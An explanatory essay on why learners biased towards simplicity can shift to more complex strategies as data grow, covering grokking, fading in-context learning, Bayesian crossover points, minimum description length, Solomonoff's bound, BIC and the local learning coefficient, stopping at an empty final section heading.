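# Why complexity-penalizing accounts predict that more complex solutions win as data grows

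## Grokking, fading in-context learning and the puzzle they pose

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, most of which reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. A great many settings of the weights usually fit the examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to reach settings that compute a simple function. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, call this tendency well documented. Networks seem to favour simple functions even before training. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers set the weights at random and examined the resulting functions. Most were simple, and in some measurements a function's probability fell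 roughly exponentially with its complexity.

Many researchers use this bias to explain why networks do well on data they weren't trained on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of such explanations, finds that they all appeal to simplicity, but that the newer ones have no proof linking their notion of simplicity to success on new data. Classical statistics has such a proof, but for a different notion of simplicity.

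In a group of experiments on small networks, a network first learned a simple method that worked on new problems. With further training on the same kind of data, a more complicated method replaced it, and this method worked only on the old problems. This is also hard to explain if training favours simple functions, because training had already found one.

Suppose a learner has to produce the plurals of English nouns. A strategy is a way of doing the task that a network could implement, such as the bare rule "add -s", or the same rule with a stored list of exceptions like "children" and "mice". Loss is the average penalty per example for poor predictions. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the strategy gave to the right answer. If the bare rule gave "children" a probability of 1/16 and the rule with the list gave it 1/2, their penalties on that word are 4 bits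 and 1 bit. The list lowers the loss but makes the strategy longer to state. A complexity cost is the penalty a theory assigns to a strategy for being more complex, and theories differ in what they count as complexity.

A simplicity prior expresses the penalty for complexity as a probability. Before seeing any nouns, the learner might treat the bare rule as 80 times as probable as the rule with the list. If it then sees "children", and the rule with the list gives that word eight times as much probability as the bare rule does, the odds in favour of the bare rule drop from 80:1 to 10:1. These new odds are the posterior odds, the relative probability of the two strategies given the data. They describe which strategies training tends to produce, and nobody programs them into the network.

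### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. Their best-known case is division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps round like the hours on a clock. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, because division by zero is excluded. They trained the network on a random half of the entries and tested it on the rest. Each number was given to the network as a bare symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, so the network could learn about the numbers only from the equations.

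Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the test half showed very little improvement until about step 100,000, and test loss rose for most of that time. Test accuracy then climbed and came close to perfect at nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking.

To show how late generalization can begin, the researchers allowed this run ten times their usual number of steps and switched off weight decay, a common setting that pulls all the weights towards zero. In a separate comparison on another table, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

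The natural interpretation is that the network first memorized some 4,656 answers, then replaced them with a general rule for division. Both strategies get the training half right. The rule is presumably simpler, so simplicity bias would lead us to expect it to win eventually, but the delay is strange.

Grokking no longer appears to be specific to arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on arithmetic tables. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that it occurs in ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear relation while keeping the coefficients small, when the fitting is done by gradient descent with weight decay. They also bounded the delay in terms of the training settings. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats what determines the delay more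 generally as an open question, and warns that similar learning curves can have different causes.

### Fading in-context learning

A study of in-context learning found the opposite change. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights, as a chatbot does when someone pastes in three samples of a format and asks for a fourth. Researchers had mostly assumed that a network which acquired this ability would keep it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that the ability can fade with longer training.

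The training data came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each input was a row of eight labeled images, followed by a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match in the row and copy its label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights and ignore the row. Both strategies give the right answer on every training input.

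To see which one was at work, the researchers built two tests. In one, they randomly relabelled two characters as 0 or 1 for each row, so only a network that read the row could beat 50%. In the other, the row held no match for the last image, so only stored labels could help. A 12-layer transformer's accuracy on the relabelled rows rose, peaked and then fell until the ability was gone, while its accuracy on the test of stored labels rose slowly. Training loss fell throughout. An earlier study with the same set-up stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, and showed no decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

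They called the effect transience and described it as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because the more general strategy appeared before the stored answers. A penalty on large weights preserved in-context learning for as long as they trained. They inferred that copying from the row needs smaller weights than storing the labels does, which hints that copying is the less complex solution.

Later work has found the same order in other small models. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial documents about 512 invented topics. As the number of documents grew, its loss on unseen topics fell towards the best attainable level and then rose again. Full-scale language models look less orderly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which the examples in the input label a cheerful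 text "negative", and the model must either follow them or rely on what it has stored. During pretraining, the models switched frequently between the two rather than showing a single rise and fall. The case for fading in-context learning therefore still rests mainly on small, controlled tasks.

### A regression task with two known strategies

With handwritten characters, nobody can write down exactly what each strategy would predict. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a task for which this is possible, and much of the later theory uses the same task.

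A task here is a hidden list of coefficients, a vector **w** with eight entries in their main experiments. The network sees up to 16 pairs of an input **x** and a target y, where

$$y = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + \varepsilon$$

and ε is random noise with variance σ² = 0.25. At each point it must predict the next target from the pairs so far. Before training, the researchers draw M task vectors from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and then freeze them. Every training sequence uses one of these M tasks, with fresh inputs and fresh noise. M is the task diversity. Testing uses both the frozen pool and new tasks from the full Gaussian.

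The generalizing strategy is ridge regression. It estimates the coefficients from the context alone:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{ridge}} = (\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}$$

Here **X** and **y** contain the inputs and targets seen so far. No estimate does better on average when the task is drawn from the Gaussian.

The memorizing strategy keeps all M tasks in store and takes a weighted average of them, with more weight on the tasks that fit the context well:

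$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big)$$

The literature calls it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error.

A pool of two tasks, each with a single coefficient, +1 or −1, shows the difference between ridge regression and the memorizing strategy. Suppose the context holds one pair, x = 1 and y = 0.8, which the +1 task produced with a little noise. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient at 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. The memorizing strategy gives nearly all the weight to +1 and estimates 0.997, much closer to the true value of 1. If the context instead holds ten noiseless pairs at x = 1 from a new task with coefficient 0.2, ridge regression gives 0.195. The memorizing strategy gives 1.000, because +1 is the closer of the two coefficients in the pool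 and more pairs from the new task only increase its weight.

On the frozen pool the memorizing strategy must win, and the reason is short. The training loss is squared error, and the best possible prediction under squared error is the average of the target given the context. When the task really is one of M equally likely vectors, that average is exactly what the memorizing strategy computes. Any other predictor f pays for its distance from it:

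$$L(f) = L(f_{\text{mem}}) + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - f_{\text{mem}})^2\big]$$

L is the expected loss on sequences from the pool. When f is ridge regression, the last term is the loss gap between the two strategies. The gap shrinks as the pool grows, because a larger sample of tasks more closely resembles the Gaussian it came from. But it stays above zero because specializing to the pool can lower the expected loss at every finite M, as Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*.

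The network stores tasks, and the advantage carries over to new sequences from the same pool, so this is not overfitting in the usual sense. That may be why Cagnetta and Christensen prefer the word "specialised" for the equivalent strategy in their model. The memorizing strategy needs 8,192 coefficients to store 1,024 tasks, while ridge regression needs no record of the pool.

Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on small pools of tasks ended up close to the memorizing strategy, and that those trained above a threshold of task diversity ended up close to ridge regression. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, followed the same task through training. With pools of 128 to 2,048 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell to the level of ridge regression and later rose, ending between the levels of the two strategies. What they called forgetting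 is the fading that Singh and colleagues saw, in a setting where both strategies have formulas.

### Two half-answers

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) calls generalization on this task "rather paradoxical". The training objective rewards the network for treating every context as one of the M stored tasks, yet for a time the network handles tasks outside the pool. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) divides the puzzle into three questions. Why does a network learn a strategy with higher training loss at all? Of the countless strategies that fall short of the best loss, why does it learn the one that matches the process that generated the tasks? And why does that strategy appear first and later get replaced?

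One explanation in the literature is that training ends with the memorizing strategy because it predicts the training data better. In the regression task, this is a theorem about expected loss. For the handwritten characters it is a conjecture, since both strategies can label every training image correctly. Singh and colleagues suggested that a transformer's attention mechanism, which looks up matching items in the input, never makes a perfectly sharp match. Copying from the row would then leave a small loss that stored labels avoid, even at 100% accuracy. But if better prediction were all that mattered, the network should learn the memorizing strategy from the start. Singh and colleagues themselves asked why in-context learning emerges at all if training does not favour it in the long run.

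Panwar and colleagues offer the other answer, which is simplicity. They reasoned that a pool of several hundred separate vectors is full of detail, while the Gaussian behind it is smooth and easy to capture, so a network biased towards simplicity reaches the Gaussian solution first. This could also explain why the loss on new tasks never came down in runs with only two, four or eight tasks, where the pool is arguably simpler than the Gaussian. They offered all this as speculation and did not separately measure how complex either solution was. A bias towards simplicity also doesn't explain why a network that has reached the simpler strategy would later leave it.

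Carroll and colleagues compare the two answers and note that each explains what the other leaves open. Turnbull and Simon doubt that there are two rival strategies. In their analysis, ridge regression is roughly an unfinished version of the memorizing strategy, so a network that generalizes has not yet finished learning to memorize. The question is then why the network learns in that order.

In grokking, a network first relies on a table of stored answers and later on a rule. When both get every training equation right, training accuracy can hardly distinguish between them. Simplicity can explain why the rule eventually succeeds, but not why the table comes first. Fading in-context learning poses the opposite problem, since simplicity explains the early solution but not the later one.

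## Theory: when accuracy outweighs a fixed complexity cost

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given evidence, combines accuracy and simplicity in one calculation. For a learner with a simplicity prior, it gives the amount of data at which a more accurate but more complex strategy becomes more probable than a simpler one.

### The posterior odds of two strategies

Let S be a simple strategy, C a more complex one, and D a set of n training examples. Neither strategy changes as the data come in. According to Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by how much more probable C made the data than S did:

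$$\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(S\mid D)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid S)}$$

In the plural example, a single word moved the odds of the rule with the list from 1/80 to 1/10.

The simplicity prior determines the first factor. A common choice is to make a strategy's prior probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, where K is its complexity in bits. Each extra bit then halves the probability, so the prior odds of C over S are $2^{-(K_C-K_S)}$.

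The second factor comes from the loss. If the examples are independent, the probability that a strategy gives to the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities it gives to the separate answers. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, so $-\log_2 P(D\mid C) = nL_C$, where $L_C$ is the average loss of C in bits per example. The same holds for S. Taking logarithms of both sides of Bayes' rule gives

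$$\log_2\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(S\mid D)} = n\,(L_S-L_C)-(K_C-K_S) = n\,\Delta L-\Delta K$$

Here ΔL is the loss gap and ΔK is the difference in complexity cost. When the result is positive, C is the more probable strategy. Every new example adds ΔL bits on average, but the formula subtracts ΔK only once. The two strategies are equally probable when the result is zero, which happens at the crossover point

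$$n^* = \frac{\Delta K}{\Delta L}$$

If the loss gap is positive, the crossover point is finite, however large the difference in complexity.

Wurgaft and colleagues also split the log odds into a loss term and a complexity term, but in their version evidence builds up more slowly than the number of examples. They start from the observation that a network's loss usually falls as a power of the amount of training, and arrive at a loss term proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, where N is the number of training steps. Their crossover point is

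$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

They fit α, β and γ to the network's behaviour, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is the difference between the two complexities after each is raised to the power β. Setting α = 0 and β = γ = 1 gives the simpler formula. With α = 1/2, doubling the numerator makes the crossover four times as late instead of twice as late. They also treat the network's output as an average of the two strategies' predictions, weighted by each strategy's posterior probability, so the network should blend the two strategies near the crossover.

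### A worked example

Suppose the simple strategy has a complexity of 1,000 bits and a loss of 0.50 bits per example, while the complex one has a complexity of 5,000 bits and a loss of 0.48. The complex strategy's complexity penalty is 4,000 bits larger, but it saves 0.02 bits per example, so the crossover is at 4,000/0.02 = 200,000 examples.

After 100,000 examples, the complex strategy has gained 2,000 bits of evidence but is still 2,000 bits behind, so the odds are $2^{2000}$ to 1 in favour of the simple strategy. After 200,100 examples, the complex strategy has gained 4,002 bits, which is 2 bits more than the difference in complexity penalties, and the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour.

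The change is abrupt. The odds are about 1,000 to 1 for the simple strategy at 199,500 examples and about 1,000 to 1 against it at 200,500. The simple strategy's lead shrinks from the first example, but a learner could see nearly 200,000 examples without any visible sign of this.

Halving the loss gap to 0.01 bits or doubling the complexity difference to 8,000 bits moves the crossover to 400,000 examples, and doing both moves it to 800,000. The crossover depends on the differences in complexity and loss, not on their ratios, so it doesn't matter that the complex strategy in this example is five times as complex as the simple one and only 4% more accurate.

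### The same comparison as description length

The minimum description length principle, a method from data compression theory, leads to the same result. Its earliest version, as Grünwald states it in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, selects the hypothesis that minimizes the length of its own description plus the length of the data when described using it.

Imagine a sender who has to transmit the n answers to someone who already has the questions. The sender first states a strategy, which takes K bits. If the strategy gave an answer the probability p, the best code for that answer takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is exactly the loss. The whole message therefore has a length of

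$$K + nL$$

Hutter (2009) points out in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* that the strategy with the shortest description also has the highest posterior probability if K is the negative logarithm of the prior probability.

On a graph of description length against the number of examples, each strategy is a straight line. The line's intercept is the strategy's complexity, and its slope is the strategy's loss. In the worked example, the simple strategy's line starts lower and climbs faster.

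| Examples | Simple strategy (bits) | Complex strategy (bits) | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | simple, by 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 51,000 | 53,000 | simple, by 2,000 |
| 200,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 | equal |
| 200,100 | 101,050 | 101,048 | complex, by 2 |
| 300,000 | 151,000 | 149,000 | complex, by 2,000 |

The graph can also include a third strategy with a complexity of 3,000 bits, halfway between the other two. If its loss is 0.487, its line is the lowest from about 154,000 to 286,000 examples, so the learner uses it before switching to the complex strategy. But a strategy of intermediate complexity can also be skipped, which happens here if its loss is 0.495, because its line is then never the lowest.

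Many strategies consist of parts that a learner can add one at a time, like the exceptions to the plural rule. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the entry for "children" takes 20 bits to state and saves 3 bits each time the word occurs. If one noun in 1,000 is "children", the entry saves an average of 0.003 bits per noun, so including it shortens the description after about 6,700 nouns. An exception that is ten times rarer needs about 67,000. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dmitry describes French verbs in similar terms. Each part of a program has an efficiency, roughly its contribution to accuracy divided by its complexity, and a programmer who is short of memory keeps only the parts above some cutoff. If the goal is the shortest description, the cutoff is 1/n, which falls as the data grow, so the learner adds common regularities before rarer exceptions.

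Marty and colleagues use these lines to explain which features an image classifier relies on when it sorts photographs of land birds and water birds. The simplest strategy uses the background, because water birds are usually photographed near water. Using the bird's own features is more complex but more accurate. The most accurate strategy also uses clues about which collection a photograph came from, and it can be more complex still. As the number of photographs grows, the strategy that gives the shortest description can change from the first to the second and then to the third. Switching to the bird's features makes the classifier more reliable on birds in unfamiliar places, but adding the collection clues makes it less reliable because they stop working there. A shift towards complexity can therefore help or harm generalization, depending on which features the more complex strategy uses.

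### Why complexity never falls

With fixed costs, the direction of change is a theorem. It holds for any number of strategies and any measure of complexity. Let A be a best strategy for $n_1$ examples and B a best strategy for some larger number $n_2$. Since A is best at $n_1$, using B there instead cannot give a shorter description, and the same holds for using A at $n_2$:

$$K_A+n_1L_A \le K_B+n_1L_B$$

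$$K_B+n_2L_B \le K_A+n_2L_A$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the complexity costs and leaves

$$(n_2-n_1)\,L_B \le (n_2-n_1)\,L_A$$

Since $n_2$ is larger than $n_1$, the loss of B is no higher than the loss of A. Rearranging the first inequality then gives

$$K_A-K_B \le n_1(L_B-L_A) \le 0$$

so B is at least as complex as A. As the data grow, the best strategy's loss never rises and its complexity never falls.

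Mathematicians call this an exchange argument because it swaps each winner for the other, and statisticians use it to study penalties. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses one for classifiers that minimize a penalty plus a multiple of the training loss. It proves that as the multiple increases, the best classifier's loss never rises and its penalty never falls. *A Unified Descriptive-Complexity Framework for Model Selection under Correlated Designs* (2026) contains the corresponding result for choosing variables in a regression, where putting more weight on complexity never leads to a more complex choice.

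Both proofs keep the dataset fixed and change the weight. In the description length $K+nL$, the weight on the loss is the number of examples, $n$. Minimizing this is equivalent to minimizing $L+K/n$. The complexity term shrinks as $n$ grows, so collecting more data has the same effect as relaxing the penalty on complexity.

The theorem allows the best strategy's complexity to stay the same as n grows. If the simplest strategy also has the lowest loss, it is best at every n. If there are finitely many strategies, the best one stops changing once it is the one with the lowest loss. The proof also requires each strategy's complexity cost and expected loss to stay constant. Costs that grow with the logarithm of the data delay the crossover but don't prevent it, because n times a constant gap in expected loss eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. Costs that grow in proportion to n can prevent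 it.

### Solomonoff's bound

Comparing two strategies shows which is better, but both may be poor. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a theory of induction in which the learner considers every process that a computer could simulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives an accessible account. The prior probability of a process μ is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The learner predicts with a mixture M, the average of all the processes' predictions, weighted by posterior probability.

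Suppose μ is the process that really produces the data. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them belongs to μ, so for any sequence of observations x

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu)$$

Over a sequence of any length, the mixture's total loss is at most K(μ) bits more than that of a predictor that knew the true process from the start. Solomonoff's result, from 1978, turns this into a limit on the errors in the predicted probabilities:

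$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1)$$

The left side adds up the expected squared errors over an infinite sequence, where $x_{<t}$ is everything before step t. O(1) is a constant independent of the sequence's length. If the true process has a complexity of 5,000 bits, the total is at most about 3,466 plus this constant. Each prediction that is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so, ignoring the constant, such errors occur fewer than 350,000 times on average, however long the sequence continues.

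The simplicity prior can therefore delay the learner in predicting a complex process well but never prevent it, and the limit on the delay is proportional to the complexity of the process. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. The guarantee is weak for short sequences. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the data eventually outweigh the prior, but the prior can strongly influence predictions early on.

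The limit applies to the mixture, and a learner that always uses the single shortest description can do much worse. Hutter explains this with theories that each predict one exact sequence. A learner that tries them in order of complexity, dropping each after its first mistake, can make 999 errors before it reaches the thousandth theory. If the learner instead takes a weighted vote among the surviving theories, each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the kth theory has weight proportional to 1/k², this learner makes at most about 20 errors in the same case. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* proves that the gap is just as wide for theories that predict probabilities. If w is the prior probability of the true process, the error bound is proportional to 1/w for a single description and to ln(1/w) for the mixture. Both learners eventually converge,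 so they differ only in how long they take.

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's mixture exactly, and a neural network can represent only some processes. The bound also requires the true process to be among those the learner considers. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* warns that both kinds of learner may otherwise fail very badly. So the bound shows what a simplicity prior permits in principle, but it does not predict when a particular network will change strategy.

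### Fitted noise, chance and ties

The loss gap in these formulas is an advantage on new examples from the same source as the training data. Training loss can exaggerate this advantage. In one of Grünwald's examples, a curve with enough adjustable terms passes exactly through every point, so it fits the random scatter too and predicts new points badly.

Storing random outcomes gives an advantage that does not build up as data grows. A strategy that stores the results of the first 1,000 coin flips saves 1,000 bits on them, but it takes about 1,000 bits to state and does no better than guessing on later flips. A real advantage, even one of 0.02 bits, recurs with every example. The memorizing strategy's advantage in the regression task also recurs, so it counts as real here.

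For the same reason, n counts independent examples, and a second pass through the same data adds no evidence. In the regression task, each training step uses new sequences, so n grows during training. In Power and colleagues' run on modular division, the network trained on the same equations throughout, so nothing in the formula changed. The formula can indicate which strategy should win for a given training set, but it cannot explain the delay before grokking.

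Chance also affects the result, because a real dataset never matches the average exactly. In *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019) show that the evidence for one fixed model over another approximately follows a normal distribution with mean nΔL and standard deviation σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the gap across examples. This holds even if both models are wrong. The advantage grows in proportion to n, but the fluctuations grow only in proportion to √n, so a real advantage eventually outweighs them.

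Suppose σ is 0.2 bits in the worked example. At 200,000 examples the standard deviation of the log odds is then 89 bits, and the loss gap takes about 4,500 examples to provide that much evidence. The 4 to 1 odds at 200,100 examples therefore describe the average log odds, and chance could easily reverse them in a particular dataset. The actual crossover would typically fall within several thousand examples of 200,000. At 100,000 examples the simple strategy leads by 2,000 bits, which is more than 30 standard deviations and far too much for chance to reverse.

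Chance matters much more when neither theory starts with a large advantage. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, write that Bayesian model selection can become "overconfident before it becomes reliable". They consider a fair coin and two wrong theories about it, one putting the probability of heads at 0.42 and the other at 0.6. The first is closer to the truth and wins in the long run. But when the two start with equal probability, the worse theory ends up with a probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets with 1,000 tosses.

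If two strategies have the same loss, their lines on the graph are parallel and the simpler one has the shorter expected description at every n. On a real dataset, its lead can also depend on the two strategies' predictions. If they always give the same probabilities, the data never change the prior odds between them. The stored answers and the rule are close to this situation late in a grokking run, so the choice between them then depends on their simplicity.

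If the strategies make different predictions that are equally good on average, chance can overturn the prior. In Yang and Zhu's example, two theories put a fair coin's probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. They are equally wrong and start with equal probability. After a million tosses, more than 99% of datasets give one theory a probability above 99%, and each theory is favored about half the time. A simplicity prior delays this effect. Each toss moves the log odds by 0.58 bits in one direction or the other, so chance is unlikely to overturn a 4,000-bit prior advantage until typical fluctuations reach that size, after about 47 million tosses.

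The loss gap must also persist. Hutter describes a case in which a rival's predictions approach those of the true process, so the total evidence against the rival levels off. If the gap on the t-th example were 100/t² bits, the evidence from an infinite sequence would total only about 164 bits, far less than the 4,000 in the worked example. The more accurate strategy would therefore never win, even though it predicted better on every example.

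### What a simplicity prior favours

A simplicity prior favours the simpler strategy by ΔK bits, whether the learner has seen ten examples or ten million. Because this advantage does not grow with the data, the posterior can come to favour a more complex strategy that has lower loss. Among strategies with equal loss, the simplest has the shortest expected description at every dataset size.

The original statement would be true if the penalty applied again with each new example. Suppose a learner minimizes L + λK, with a weight λ that stays the same as the data grow. Over n examples, the total loss is nL and the total penalty is nλK, so n cancels when we compare two strategies. The simple strategy then wins at every dataset size if λΔK is larger than ΔL, which in the worked example requires only that λ exceed 0.000005. Weight decay often works this way, since programmers usually add it to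 the average loss with a constant coefficient. This may be why a penalty on large weights preserved in-context learning for as long as Singh and colleagues trained, if copying from the row needs smaller weights than storing the labels.

A related objection to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, is that simple models are of little use in a complex world. Grünwald answers that the preference is a strategy for learning from small samples and does not imply that simple models are more likely to be true. In his example, a learner fits polynomials, sums of powers of x, to noisy measurements of the exponential function eˣ. No polynomial equals this function exactly, but higher powers allow a closer match. With few measurements, a low-degree polynomial works best because a complicated one would mostly fit the noise. As measurements accumulate, the minimum description length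 principle selects higher and higher degrees, and the fitted curve converges on the true one.

A complex strategy can win without being the right one. In *The Spectre of Too Many Species*, Leaché, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied a program that uses DNA to judge whether two populations belong to one species or two. They simulated two populations that exchanged so many migrants that biologists would call them a single species. The program compared a one-species model with a more complex two-species model. Neither allowed for migration, so both were wrong, but the two-species model was very slightly less wrong. Their calculations indicate that the two-species model's posterior probability approaches 100% as the number of DNA regions grows.

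## Theory: a complexity cost that grows with the logarithm of the data

The rule "add -s" takes the same number of bits to state no matter how many nouns the learner has seen, but the precision needed to state a network's weights depends on how much data they have to fit.

Suppose the number is a coin's probability of heads, and the true value is 0.54. Rounding it to 0.5 raises the loss by 0.0032 nats per toss on average. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) Over 100 tosses, rounding adds 0.3 nats, which hardly matters. Over 10,000 tosses, it adds 32 nats, enough to almost rule out the rounded value. A hundred times as much data justifies stating roughly one more decimal place.

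In a network, a strategy corresponds to a region of weight settings that behave almost identically. A setting that is slightly off adds a small amount ε to the loss on each example, or nε over n examples. As long as nε is well below 1 nat, the data barely reduce that setting's probability relative to the best one. The settings that still fit are therefore roughly those whose per-example loss is within 1/n of the best, and this region shrinks as n grows. The complexity cost is the negative logarithm of this region's share of the prior probability. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* illustrates the idea with a single weight, where the widths of the broad prior and the narrow posterior peak determine the penalty, which the paper calls the Occam factor.

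### The Bayesian information criterion

The size of the cost is easiest to calculate when the loss is shaped like a bowl. Suppose the loss rises by Rδ² when a weight is off by δ, where R is a constant. Over n examples, the probability of the data then falls by a factor of $e^{-nR\delta^2}$. Adding this up over all values of δ gives

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-nR\delta^2}\,d\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{nR}}$$

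The negative logarithm of the right-hand side is ½ ln n plus a constant. Each weight therefore costs ½ ln n, and a model with d weights has a total of

$$nL + \frac{d}{2}\ln n$$

apart from terms that do not grow with n. This is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, and the model with the lowest total wins. Schwarz (1978) derived it in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* for problems such as choosing the degree of a polynomial. He proved that the error in the approximation stays within a fixed bound as n grows, for independent observations and a standard class of linear models. The prior affects only the part that does not grow.

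An earlier criterion by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike has a fixed penalty of 1 nat per parameter. Schwarz's penalty is larger with eight or more examples, and the difference grows with the number of examples.

*DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies BIC to 61 noisy points from the curve y = x². The best straight line has a loss of 0.9668 per point and the best quadratic has 0.9283, so the quadratic lowers the total loss by 61 × 0.0385 = 2.35 nats. Its extra coefficient adds a penalty of half of ln 61, or 2.06 nats, so BIC narrowly favors the quadratic. A cubic lowers the total loss by only another 0.02 nats and adds another 2.06 nats to the penalty. If the loss gap between the line and the quadratic were the same on smaller datasets, BIC would favor the line with fewer than about 51 points.

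### Why counting weights fails for networks

BIC assumes that every change to the weights changes the predictions, and that the loss curves upward in every direction from the best setting. Statisticians call models with these properties regular, and all others, including neural networks, singular. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by a weight b and then by a weight a. Only the product ab affects the output, so doubling a and halving b changes nothing, and the two weights together need only as much precision as one. If a is zero, b can take any value without affecting the output. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) points out that BIC is not valid for singular models.

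The mathematician Sumio Watanabe found the formula that replaces it. As Watanabe (2012) states it in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*,

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + R_n$$

$F_n$ is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, averaged over weight settings according to the prior. Researchers also apply the formula to separate regions of one network's weights. A region with lower free energy then has more posterior probability, so free energy plays the part that description length played for fixed costs. $L_n(w_0)$ is the average loss on the n examples at the best setting, $w_0$. The learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity. The multiplicity, m, is a positive whole number that makes a small correction, and $R_n$ is a random term whose typical size settles down as n grows. Most applications keep only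 the two largest terms:

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda\ln n$$

In a regular model λ equals d/2, which gives BIC again, but in a singular model it can be much smaller. For example, Watanabe works through a small neural network with three weights for which λ is 3/4, whereas d/2 would be 3/2.

### What the local learning coefficient measures

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain λ as a statement about volume. Take a solution, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. When m is 1 and ε is small, this volume shrinks as a power of ε, and the local learning coefficient is that power:

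$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

Since the settings that still fit n examples are roughly those within 1/n of the best loss, we can set ε = 1/n. Taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\ln V(1/n) = \lambda\ln n + \text{constant}$$

which is the complexity cost in the free energy formula. The rigorous proof takes far more work, because it has to deal with every shape that the loss can have near a solution.

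The coefficient λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the region when ε is halved. With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2+w_2^2$, λ is 1 and halving ε halves the region. With a loss of $w_1^2w_2^4$, λ is 1/4 and halving ε removes only about 16% of the region. The second network still has two weights, but they can be specified much less precisely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the coefficient as a measure of "effective local complexity". Researchers can estimate the coefficient in trained networks.

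A low λ does not have to mean a short program. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$$

Here $f_1$ is a very simple function, such as one that returns its input unchanged, and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes the simple function, and λ is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes the table, and λ is 1/16, because $w^8$ stays close to zero over a wide range of w. The table therefore has the lower complexity cost in this model, even though it takes a much longer program to write down. Lau and colleagues admit that the example is contrived. They suspect that the weights of a real network work more like source code, which would make the two notions of complexity agree more closely, but they leave the question open.

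### When the complex solution wins

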